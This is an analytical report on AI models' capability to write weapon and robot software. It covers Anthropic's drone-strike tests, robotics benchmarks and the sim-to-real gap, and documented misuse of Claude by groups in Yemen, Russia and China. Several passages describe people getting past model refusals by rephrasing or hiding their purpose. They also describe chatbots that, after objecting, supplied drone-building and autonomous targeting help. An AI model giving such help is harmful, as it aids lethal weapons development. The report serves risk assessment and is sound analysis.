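In September 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) alongside a separate report on real misuse of Claude, which included weapons work. In the drone tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle, drop an object near a target, or reach a destination while someone interfered with its satellite navigation. Each model worked alone and had a fixed number of test flights to improve its code.

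| | Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | Hits across all nine settings | Flights with a typical drop within 5 metres of a slowly moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 80% | 47% | 20% | 76% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 70% | 20% | 13% | 77% |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 53% | 17% | 10% | 69% |
| **Kimi K3** | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 53% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | Missed most |

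Scores fell steeply as conditions became more realistic. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. When the drop target was weaving in gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, Mythos 5 on 7% and Mythos Preview on 4%, while the other two models almost never succeeded. Every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when satellite navigation was undisturbed. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

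The hit rates count every launch, including early ones in which a model was still finding its mistakes, so they may understate how reliable the finished program was. Each model's 60 launches per setting came from only five independent development sessions, so the difference between 70% and 80% may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 5% and 80%.

Anthropic argues that the results are a lower bound on what the models could do, because they had no internet, no library of complete solutions and no human partner, and a motivated person would provide all three. This is reasonable for software, since a person could catch some of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. It is less convincing for weapons. The simulated world looked much simpler than the real one, although some things, such as camouflage, were easier to achieve there. Nobody had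 to buy, assemble or repair anything, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now.

The tests also had no human baseline, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. Opus 5's 80% result therefore shows only that the model can write working software for an easy version of the task.

In the vehicle-strike task, the software received its target at the start, so the task tested semi-autonomous attack. Success would not show that a model can write software that decides what to attack. The drop task comes somewhat closer to testing that, because the software had to find its target with a camera, but the designers had still chosen the target.

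Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer, matters because it is an open-weight model, so people can run it without a company's classifiers. It did fairly well at drops and poorly at almost all harder tasks. The gap between its scores and those of the best closed models is still large, but it could close quickly. Anthropic warns that this gap "should not be mistaken for safety".

The table compares five models rather than following one series over several years, so it is weak evidence of how fast the ability is growing. Drone-Bench includes models going back to GPT-4o, so it is better evidence of a trend, though for a more harmless task.

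### Results from outside Anthropic

Anthropic has an interest in the results of these tests. Strong results make its models look capable, and Anthropic cites them in its September post to support new classifiers and a policy of protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips. There is no particular reason to think the numbers are false, since the company also reported many failures of its own models and Andon Labs ran Drone-Bench independently. But a developer chooses which tasks to run and which models to compare. For example, the published drone results from the weapons tests include no OpenAI or Google model.

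Holder, an aerospace engineer who works on autonomous flight, built a separate benchmark with a similar name, DroneBench, in 2026. Its four simulated tasks are to control an unknown system, estimate a drone's position, fly a drone to a point, and train a small model to steer by images. Claude models' scores rose from about 20% to about 60% in three months, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on every task. Holder had solved the tasks himself, most of them in an hour or two. Based on models' performance on other programming tasks of that length, he would have expected a score closer to 80%. He suggests that models do worse on drone tasks because much of the best flight code is private and so is missing from their training data.

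These results broadly match Anthropic's on the direction and speed of progress, and they have some of the same weaknesses. Holder used no real hardware, ran the image task only once per model because of its cost, and kept his code private, partly to discourage developers from training for the test.

Holder also doubts that uplift is the main danger. He thinks the necessary knowledge is not very hard to find, and that a sufficiently motivated person could have built an autonomous drone in 2022. Project Fetch gives some support to the opposite view, since four capable people with internet access spent half a day failing to connect to a robot. Both views can be right, because AI may mainly save time for a determined person but still make the project possible for someone who would otherwise have given up early.

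Models do much worse when they steer a machine directly instead of writing a program for it. In DrivingBench, three researchers gave Claude, GPT and Grok models control of a real Toyota Corolla in a car park, with a person's foot over the brake. AutoSpies' *Researchers Find that AI Models Struggle With Even The Most Basic Driving* reports that each model had three attempts at a short course between cones, and that the car kept stopping because every command came from a distant data centre. According to 4troxoi.gr's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο*, eight of the 11 attempts covered no more than 11% of the course. Grok mistook a gap between the cones for a gate and drove off the course after two commands. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt.

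*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* put models in direct control of drones and found that small open models navigated well but often broke the rules for issuing commands or failed to end the task properly. These faults are serious when a model flies the drone itself, but a model that writes a program beforehand can leave issuing commands and ending the task to ordinary code. DrivingBench and the drone study therefore provide little evidence about the danger from AI-written software.

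The program around the model affected results on real robots, as it had in the simulated tests by Wang and colleagues. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failure in one test may not be a fixed limit of the model.

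Laurente-Ticong's article mainly covers a newer test, which the firm Artificial Analysis released on November 25, 2026. Nine models wrote and ran code for a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and were then tested on scenes they had not seen. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100 with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

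All nine models earned full marks for walking the robot through a warehouse without disturbing any packages, but they handled objects poorly. No model got a single item of laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. They succeeded at putting a box on a shelf only when the robot pressed it between its palms, without using the fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

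The models are better at making robots walk than grasp, which affects some risks more than others. A drone used only for surveillance doesn't need to grasp anything, and flying is close to what the models already do well. A robot built to assemble other machines would have to pick up small parts and fit them together, which is much harder than loading a dishwasher.

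## From working code to a physical machine

In nearly all of these tests, somebody else had prepared the machine. Anthropic's teams received a finished robot dog, and the simulated drones came ready to fly. A person who starts with only a program has to obtain, assemble and maintain a machine.

### What code cannot supply

| | What an AI system can do | What it cannot do by itself |
|---|---|---|
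| **Parts** | List them, and order them if it has a payment account | Make a supplier deliver, or check what is in the box |
| **Assembly** | Direct a person step by step | Hold a tool, or feel that a joint is loose |
| **Power** | Estimate how much the machine needs and order a battery | Charge the battery, or stop it from weakening with age |
| **Calibration** | Ask for measurements and correct the program to fit them | Take measurements that the machine's own sensors don't provide |
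| **Repair** | Suggest what broke and order a replacement | Fit the replacement |
| **Field tests** | Plan the test and study the recordings | Carry the machine outdoors and collect it after a crash |
| **Payload** | Write code that triggers a release | Supply the payload |

Calibration means measuring how a particular machine differs from its specification and adjusting the software to account for the differences. A payload is what a machine carries to do its job. In a weapon, it is the part that injures people or destroys things. Code helps least with the payload, because the obstacles there are dangerous materials and the laws that control them.

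In most of the other rows, the AI can direct a person but knows only what that person reports. A misplaced wire produces no error message, and a beginner may not know to mention it.

Experts can also do worse when they work through an AI. Li and colleagues cite a case study of four engineers at a company that programs industrial robots. The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with a coding agent, and 14 without it. When using the agent, they missed being able to watch the robot's movements in the manufacturer's simulator.

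### A reporter's attempt to build an attack drone

*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with no engineering training, tested how far chatbots could take a beginner. He tried to build a drone that would find a target, follow it and release a payload with no person involved. He used chalk as a harmless stand-in for an explosive. The project took 11 months, according to Mother Jones, which collaborated on it and on a companion video.

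Smith asked four chatbots for help: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They raised concerns, including that the result could kill people, but after about an hour of conversation each gave him shopping lists and instructions for assembly, wiring and programming. Much later, when he described his aim more plainly, one replied, "I can't help build this one." After nearly another hour it resumed helping, but only with the camera and detection, not with flight control or release. Smith got past that limit too. The refusals delayed his 11-month project by a few hours.

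The hardware took most of the rest. He had planned to buy a kit for about $1,500, but the kits were out of stock. He waited a month for a more expensive one that never arrived, then bought dozens of separate parts and learned to solder. Wiring diagrams were missing or wrong, and the chatbots were bad at identifying when he had connected one of a dozen wires in the wrong place.

He also hired people, including a young man who knew circuits and remote-controlled vehicles, and drone experts in Africa and South Asia. One of these experts made mistakes of his own, and Smith eventually paid a local expert to interpret the advice from abroad.

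The software took much less time. In a single day, with a chatbot's help, Smith programmed a small on-board computer to recognise and track a type of moving target, and to signal a motor to release an object.

On its first attempts to take off, the drone tipped, caught the ground and flipped over, which ruined its propellers. On a windy day it tumbled across the ground while Smith chased it. After fitting more new propellers, he flew it with a radio controller and landed it gently. Then, in late July, he let it fly a stored route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, traced the route, returned to within a few feet of its starting point and hit the ground at high speed. The drone had followed its latitude and longitude correctly but had badly mishandled altitude. Smith attributes the crash to AI's poor grasp of the physical world. His account does not establish whether a chatbot, a hired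 expert or Smith himself made the mistake.

Smith describes no flight in which the drone tracked a target or dropped the chalk, so it apparently never flew using the software that would have made it an autonomous weapon. Even a perfect landing would have shown only that the drone could navigate by itself, and the ICRC does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon for that alone.

The outcome doesn't support Mother Jones's claim that the project is a sign AI will soon let "anyone" build such a weapon. Smith had most of a year, a budget and several paid experts, and he ended up with a wreck. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, also made a well-known film about killer drones, so it has an interest in the alarming interpretation, although Smith is frank about his failures.

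A narrower and more convincing worry is that the chatbots might matter most to people who can build a drone but cannot write software that recognises a target. Smith took a day to get target tracking working. His delays came from soldering, wiring and learning to take off, which many drone hobbyists can already do, so they could begin roughly where he finished.

Even in Smith's case, it is unclear how much the chatbots helped. Nobody repeated the project with the same hired experts and no AI, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. It also involved only one person, who never tried to obtain a real payload. Smith predicts that such a project will succeed "now, or next year, or within a few years." Models are improving quickly, so it is plausible that they will overcome the software mistakes on that timeline, but better models won't fix delivery problems such as a missing kit.

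### Why code that passes in simulation fails on a real machine

Specialists also lose machines between the computer and the field. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the problem, separate two things that people often confuse. One is how much the simulated world differs from the real one. The other is how much performance a particular controller loses when it moves between them, which is the simulation gap as defined earlier. They write it as

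G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the controller's average score in each world. If the score is simply the success rate, a controller that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time in reality has a gap of 30 percentage points.

A controller that tolerates errors can work well on a real machine after training in a crude simulation, so nobody has to build a perfect simulator.

The survey lists many sources of error. Simulators usually treat a robot's frame as rigid, but real frames bend and vibrate. Joints have some play, and parts wear out. Friction changes with speed, and a foot or finger can stick and then suddenly slip. A battery's voltage depends on its temperature and age, and it drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so the motors may be weakest when the program requires the most from them. Engineers can measure some of these effects and add them to the simulator,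 but turbulent air is chaotic, so even an excellent model cannot predict each gust.

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for machines that AI systems had designed. They gave four coding agents a stock of about 3,000 parts, including motors and pieces like those of a construction toy. The agents had to design and write motor programs for small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a hanging rope. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then hand-built every design that passed a crossing task in simulation and ran it on a real course.

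The first simulator relied on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears slid away from each other.

One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then asked for simple bench tests. These showed, for example, that one kind of connecting pin held less than a fifth of the twisting force the simulator had assumed. The agent also compared videos of the failed runs with their simulations and corrected the simulator until they matched. After that, 66% of the new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The rate was 77% at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 42% at the hardest.

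The researchers next showed each agent videos of its own failures at the two easier levels. The agents redesigned their robots, people rebuilt them, and the share that crossed rose from 73% to 93%. The 93% is not a measure of reliability, because a design counted as a success if it crossed once in up to three tries, and the agents had already seen what went wrong on that exact course. The robots also had no sensors to guide them and ran their motors on a preset schedule.

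In other work the gap has been smaller. Li and colleagues describe ReSkill, a system that rebuilds a real task in simulation from one human demonstration and develops its program there. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In a project on robotic endoscopy, by contrast, a controller that had looked good on recorded data completed none of 16 physical insertions. A coding agent then received the results of real attempts, labelled by people, and raised the number of successes from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four versions.

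Flying drones avoid some of the worst problems because they touch nothing in the air. Aljalbout and colleagues note that controllers trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Specialists who knew their aircraft well built those controllers, but their success is a reason not to assume that the simulation gap will protect anyone from drones. The gap is a bigger obstacle for robots that grasp, climb or assemble.

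### Why physical trials are slow

The RoboBuilder agents ran 16,427 simulations, about 120 for every robot that people built. The 135 physical robots took an estimated 240 hours to assemble, repair and test, or nearly two hours each. The median design that passed had 114 pieces and would take about 80 minutes to put together. It used 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing design with the fewest pieces on the same test, and about 20 of its pieces had to go into places that earlier ones blocked. Nobody had asked the agents to make their robots easy to build, and a design that is awkward to assemble takes no extra work to simulate.

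A finished machine still needs preparation before each trial. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), even the standard benchmarks for real robots mostly depend on a person to arrange the scene every time. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that the time operators spent setting up, running and watching trials rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials. A programmer, by contrast, can start a thousand software tests with one command. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) attributes much of the progress of coding agents to this advantage of working in a digital medium, which the physical world does not offer by default.

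Physical tests also have to be repeated many times, because wind, friction and starting position vary. A machine that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row (0.9^10). To be 95% confident that a machine works at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. An armed force can run that many tests, but a person with only one drone may lose it in the first.

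Researchers are automating some of this labour. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people help coding agents set up a workspace once, with safety limits, an automatic check of the result and a way to reset the scene. The agents then run trials on real robot arms and improve the controllers themselves. Adding robots shortens the time they need. Li and colleagues cite another system that ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help only three times. *ScaleEvals* (2026) tries to avoid resets by testing robots continuously, starting each attempt in the scene the last one left.

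These methods do not transfer easily from tabletop robots, which rarely break anything, to drones, because a failed trial can end with the drone wrecked and far away.

### How much of a machine AI can design

AI systems had already designed working robot bodies before coding agents became useful in robotics. In 2023 a team led by Northwestern University used a program to design a walking robot from scratch in 26 seconds on a laptop. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that the program, which was not a language model, began with a simulated block containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The simulator calculated how fast the block moved, then worked backwards to find how shifting or resizing each hole and moving each muscle would change the speed. The program then adjusted all the holes and muscles at once. After nine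 revisions the block had legs and moved half its body length per second.

Making the robot took much longer than designing it. Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution* (2023) describes how people printed moulds, filled them with liquid silicone and waited a couple of hours for it to set. They glued the two halves together and connected an outside air supply to drive the muscles. They also coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch so that the friction would match the simulator. The physical robot walked, and moved significantly further than an unoptimised one. But Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* points out that these machines were simple and could only scoot along in a straight line.

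Duke University's *Text2Robot* (2024) begins with a written description of the robot. AI models turn the description into a shape, add joints and train many versions to walk, then keep the best. The full process takes several hours to a day, according to WUNC's *Duke researchers create program that can 3D print functional robots* (2025). People then print the body and add bought motors and electronics. Assembly takes minutes because the researchers planned for it when they laid out the components.

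Designs from language models have needed more correction. *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs often make little physical sense for robots with complex interactions, such as flexible "continuum" robots. The researchers had to add feedback from a simulator and from people. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes a four-legged robot built from an AI-generated design after researchers simplified its torso, left off its head and tail, and worked out by hand how to fasten it together. The robot walked indoors on video, though without the arm it was meant to carry. The researchers have not yet measured how well the simulated performance transfers to the physical robot.

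The coding agents in RoboBuilder did better, at least on easy problems. In simulation they solved 98% of tasks at the easiest level and 48% at the hardest. They could also write the computer-aided design (CAD) code for one custom part per robot, which people then printed, and these parts solved nine tasks that the agents had failed with standard parts alone. Each agent could get across nine or ten of the ten easiest obstacles by designing a different robot for each, but no single robot crossed more than six. A useful machine usually has to do several things at once, so this weakness matters more than the agents' high scores on separate obstacles.

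AI can also speed up the design of electronics. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes how software from the company Quilter arranged 843 components on two circuit boards and routed the connections between them. An engineer had already designed the circuit, chosen the components and set the limits for the layout. Engineers then spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the result, compared with a quoted 428 hours for a similar job without AI. Conventional factories made and assembled the boards, and the computer started on the first try. These are Quilter's own figures, and the time saving applies only to the layout stage.

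Automated manufacturing has come furthest with objects that need few parts. *A standardised platform for translational advances in fluidic soft systems* (2025) describes a soft robot that is 3D-printed in one piece, with air channels in place of electronics. After printing, a mechanism turns the robot upright and it can walk off the printer's plate, though it still needs to be connected to an outside air supply.

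An MIT system turns a spoken or typed request into a finished piece of furniture. TecnoAndroid's *Robot al lavoro* explains that one AI model produces a three-dimensional shape, another decides where each component goes, and a robot arm assembles the object. The system builds chairs and shelves from just two types of prefabricated parts, according to Así Sucede's *Sistema robótico con IA fabrica objetos a partir de descripciones*. The process resembles the popular idea of asking a computer for a machine and receiving it, but a shelf has no motors, wires or battery and needs no calibration.

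### What would make building easier

Somebody who buys a ready-made robot can already skip the assembly and most of the repairs that defeated Smith, and go almost directly to writing software, as Anthropic's teams did with their robot dogs. Small robots are also getting cheaper. *Design of Q8bot* (Wu and Hong, 2025) describes a four-legged walking robot about the size of a smartphone, built from parts that cost $300. In a preliminary study, people working alone assembled it in under an hour on average. A robot this small can carry very little, so it is better evidence of how easy robots have become to build than of any danger.

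Modules are a middle ground between a finished robot and separate parts. *Максимально дивні*, from 24tv.ua, describes a later Northwestern project in which each module has its own motor, battery and computer. An AI program chooses how to join the modules by testing designs in simulation, and people can assemble the result very quickly. The robots crossed gravel, mud and tree roots outdoors, and kept moving after losing a limb. However, they could not see their surroundings, so they were much better at handling rough ground than at reaching a chosen destination.

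A builder can order some parts from a contract manufacturer instead of making them in a workshop. Wu and Hong ordered Q8bot's custom electronics from online vendors, and Quilter had its boards made in much the same way. The customer supplies a design file and receives a finished board. An AI system with a payment account could in principle place the order, so this step may soon need very little human work. But the manufacturer delivers parts rather than a tested machine, and the order gives someone outside the project a chance to ask questions.

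General-purpose robots that can assemble other machines would make the most difference, but they are the least ready. In the humanoid tests, AI-written programs could rarely put a dish in a rack. Assembly also requires the AI to determine whether each step worked. In the comparison that Li and colleagues cite, none of the thirteen AI judges scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks involving close contact, which is little better than guessing.

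An error like this can spoil the steps that follow. In another cited study, an AI system used a robot to take apart electric-car batteries. With one way of operating the robot, in 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task, the system recorded screws as removed when they were still in place. A robot that made this mistake while building a machine would fit the next part over a loose one.

Robots would need far better hands and checks than these to build other robots without people. For future work, Nehme and colleagues list robots that build and test an agent's designs.

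## People who have used AI to write weapon software

Matt Smith, the reporter whose drone crashed, had target-tracking software in a day but spent most of a year on everything else. A group that already has engineers, a workshop and a supply of parts may need little besides the software. Anthropic found several such groups among its users.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them involved conventional weapons, a kind of misuse that Anthropic had not identified in its previous report. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to develop software for weapons or targeting. All six involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos classes.

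According to Anthropic, the users in these four cases already had expertise in the weapons hardware and access to it. Unlike Smith, they were not beginners, which affects what we can conclude about uplift from these cases.

### A rocket cell in northern Yemen

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Only the rocket is known to have reached a field test.

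The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, in place of human software engineers. Claude worked on the software that steers and steadies a vehicle in flight. It adapted an open-source autopilot to the group's flight computer and ran a simulated flight. Burke's drone project also started with an open-source autopilot but didn't modify it. The group managed several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code.

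People in the group chose the goals, divided up the work, supplied the hardware and fired the rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group got help with other requests by hiding their purpose.

The rocket test appears to have failed. Anthropic infers this because the group asked Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not give the cause, which could have been the software, the motor or a loose connection. It had only a limited view of the wider programme and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

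Even so, the return to Claude is significant because a coding agent cannot watch a rocket fly, but people can give it the test results and have it look for the fault. Skilled people are better at this than Smith was, because they know what to record and can tell when an explanation makes no sense.

After Anthropic banned its accounts, the group could no longer use Claude to write code. It could still test code, because it had already built simulation tools that work offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

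### Russian freelancers and a drone swarm

The case that most resembles popular fears of killer robots involved a small team in Russia. Anthropic believes they were freelancers with ties to a regional university who did both civilian and military work, rather than a state body. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other state-backed funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work.

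The team wanted a swarm of drones that would fly into their targets and explode. Claude Code wrote and tested software for the drones to coordinate, steer towards a target by camera and give the command to detonate. Other parts of the software were meant to detect drones by sound and locate enemy drone pilots. A small on-board language model, separate from Claude, would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base.

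The software was designed so that the on-board model could select a target and trigger the detonation with no person involved, and "person" was one of the target types. The weapon would therefore count as autonomous under both the ICRC and US definitions. A coding agent has now been used to write target-selection software, although nobody is known to have used it in flight.

The people decided what the swarm should do, rented computing power and trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine they had collected online. The model labelled what it detected as "enemy" or "friendly". Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for it, and footage that people chose to post is a poor sample of what a drone would see. Even correctly identifying someone as a person would not show whether they were a soldier, a medic or a farmer.

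The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which is a more demanding test than simulation alone but much less demanding than a flight. The work began in mid-May 2026, so it had lasted at most three and a half months by the end of August. That is fast for so many connected pieces of software, if they worked. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because no model in the simulated weapons tests described earlier could consistently hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle.

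Anthropic banned the accounts in this case too, but Claude Code had saved its work in the team's files, and neither the on-board model nor the image-recognition model needed a connection to Anthropic.

### Two projects in China

The third operation concerned a defensive weapon that would destroy incoming torpedoes. The user claimed to work for a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to sell to China's navy, but it could not identify a specific organisation.

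Much of Claude's output was paperwork. It drafted a specification for the fire-control system, which aims the weapon and times its response, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. It also compared the design with American systems, using public information. After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to criticise it as a hostile expert, then used the criticism to improve the next version. Claude also wrote some of the fire-control software and a plan for testing it.

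The specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval, which would have let the project move on to certification and operational testing. Anthropic does not report that the project got that far. The user presumably still has the documents.

In the remaining case, a user in China had Claude build software for planning electronic warfare, which uses radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radar and communications. Anthropic believes the user was a defence researcher. Account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Claude wrote about 16 modules and revised them through 12 versions. The software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect and how well jamming would work, ranked targets by which to suppress first, and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days.

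Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. The change suggests what the software was for, but it does not suggest that anyone planned an attack, since armed forces routinely simulate wars they do not intend to start.

This software plans attacks and does not steer a weapon, so its errors don't cause a visible crash, as errors in a drone's code can. If it overestimates how well jamming works, it still produces a neat ranking of targets, and the error might be discovered only in a war. Claude could make the software run without errors, but somebody with real measurements would have to check the physics.

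The user had also connected the software to another AI model on an internal network, so at least some of its AI functions could continue after the ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a similar case in Mali. An account had used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect the system.

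Anthropic banned every account it could link to a weapons group, which ended the group's known use of Claude. In at least two of the four cases, the group had tools that could work without Claude, so the bans may not have "shut down the whole operation", as Anthropic writes they did.

### A rifle that took spoken orders

Cutting off access does more when a weapon needs the model to run. In January 2025, videos spread online of a hobbyist engineer with a rifle on a motorised mount. He had connected it to an OpenAI service that lets programmers add spoken conversation to their products. In one video he told the system they were under attack and from which directions, and the mount swung round and fired, apparently with blanks. When the news site Futurism asked about it, OpenAI said it had already identified a violation of its policies and told the developer to stop. It also cut off his access.

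Unlike Claude in the four cases above, the model interpreted speech and issued commands while the rifle was in use. It ran in a distant data centre, so the voice control stopped working once OpenAI closed the account. The engineer still had the mount and the rifle, and could have connected a different speech model.

The videos were alarming, but the AI contributed little to the danger. The man said when to fire and roughly where, so this was not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. He could have aimed and fired it with a joystick instead. The part that took skill was building the mount, and he evidently already had that skill.

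### Engineers replaced, time saved or a new ability

Anthropic defines uplift in its misuse report as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The definition used so far is stricter, because it compares AI with the best other help available. For a weapons programme, that help could come from hired engineers, open-source software, a foreign supplier or theft. Theft is a realistic option. In another operation in the same report, hackers whom Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage used Claude throughout their attacks and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

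There is fairly good evidence that AI did the work of engineers. Anthropic says the Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of human programmers, and the division into writer, researcher and reviewer looks like a small software team. In its companion tests, Anthropic describes the people who can write such code as scarce and expensive. However, the report does not show that the group tried and failed to find engineers. Claude may have replaced people the group could have hired, or freed its own engineers for other work.

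Bruce Schneier, a security expert, expects more cases like this one. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) writes that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". A reader commented on the blog post that guidance for a drone or rocket of this kind is a group project for second-year undergraduates, and that university rocket clubs already build control systems from cheap computers and open-source code. The comment is not an expert analysis, but if capable students can do the work, the group in Yemen probably could have managed without Claude, only more slowly. However, keeping a student rocket stable is easier than making one home in on a target, and the test seems to have failed even with Claude's help.

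Anthropic does not name the group. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* identifies the Houthis as the likely group because this Iran-backed movement controls much of northern Yemen. If so, the group belonged to an organisation that could already hit distant targets. CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, describes Houthi ballistic missiles that struck or narrowly missed ships 300 to 600 kilometres away, and calls the attacks "significant feats of marksmanship". The attacks happened before the period that Anthropic's report covers.

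The Houthis have also relied on imported components, which a chatbot cannot supply. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components from ships seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds a continuing supply of Iranian origin. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, says that the Houthis claim to make their own weapons but need imported components "at every level", and that bombing and interceptions at sea threaten this supply. A group in this position might value being able to write its own guidance software because it would depend less on foreign engineers, though it would still need foreign parts.

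AI can help with the paperwork for buying parts. In one of Anthropic's two other weapons cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and compare prices for about 40 items per tender. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic believes they were for Russian government and defence customers. In the other, a user in China used Claude to collect public information about foreign microwave weapons and the companies that make their components. Neither case involved writing weapon software, but procurement takes up much of a project's time, and helping with it is one of the few ways a language model can shorten a project.

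How much time AI saves in total depends on how much of the project was programming. Suppose that software takes up a fraction s of the original schedule and that AI makes it k times faster. If the stages follow one another, the new schedule as a fraction of the old one is

T = (1 − s) + s/k

In a hypothetical project where software is 30% of the work, using AI to write it ten times faster would cut the schedule to 73% of its former length, from twelve months to just under nine. Even instant software could not bring it below 70%. If programming and documents were 80% of the work, the same speedup would cut the schedule to 28%. This difference suggests why the torpedo and electronic-warfare projects, whose documents and planning software needed no launch site, probably saved a larger share of their total time than the rocket project did.

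The formula does not apply to a group that could not write the software without AI. The most serious claim about uplift is that AI makes such a group's project possible, and none of the four cases demonstrates this. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* implies something like it, since "vibecoding" means having an AI write software without knowing how to program. Anthropic, however, describes people with existing expertise who ran a sustained programme. Both descriptions could be partly right if these people were missile engineers who could not program well, but nothing Anthropic has published shows whether they were.

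The skilled groups may have learned less from AI than Smith did, but they were in a much better position to use what they got from it. Anthropic expects AI both to give new expertise to groups with few resources and to increase the output of states that are short of engineers.

A large relative improvement for a novice can matter less than a small one for an expert. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a certain weapon from 0.1% to 1%, and a skilled group's from 40% to 50%. The novice becomes ten times as likely to succeed but gains less than one percentage point, while the skilled group becomes only 1.25 times as likely but gains ten points. The total effect also depends on how many people try. On average, AI would add one completed weapon if ten skilled groups tried and nine if a thousand novices did.

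Whether skilled groups or novices pose the greater risk depends heavily on how many of each make a serious attempt, and nobody has good figures for this. For now, the documented cases give more reason to worry about skilled groups. All four had a plausible use for the software, and two got as far as real hardware. As models improve and ready-made machines get cheaper, novices could account for more of the risk, because both changes remove obstacles that skilled groups have already overcome.

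### What one company can see

These cases come from Anthropic's own account of how people misused Claude, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the underlying conversations. As with its simulated weapons tests, Anthropic has an interest in striking results. It also has reasons to play the cases down, because it is embarrassing that people used Claude to work on missiles and attack drones and that the company's safeguards did not stop all of it.

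In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to run cyberattacks with little human help. Several security specialists accepted that AI had sped up the attacks but thought Anthropic had exaggerated its claim and downplayed the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The same criticism could apply to the weapons cases. Claude plausibly wrote a great deal of code, but it is harder to know how much of it the engineers kept, corrected or threw away.

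Anthropic also sees only what passes through its service, so it can read a request to explain a failed rocket test but cannot inspect the rocket. Much of what it knows about users comes from account data and what they typed, and some of them lied, apparently including the supposed American torpedo manufacturer. The company's statement that its researchers have found people "successfully using models for this kind of work" is therefore reasonable if it refers to writing software, but it would be misleading as a description of working weapons, because the only known field test appears to have failed.

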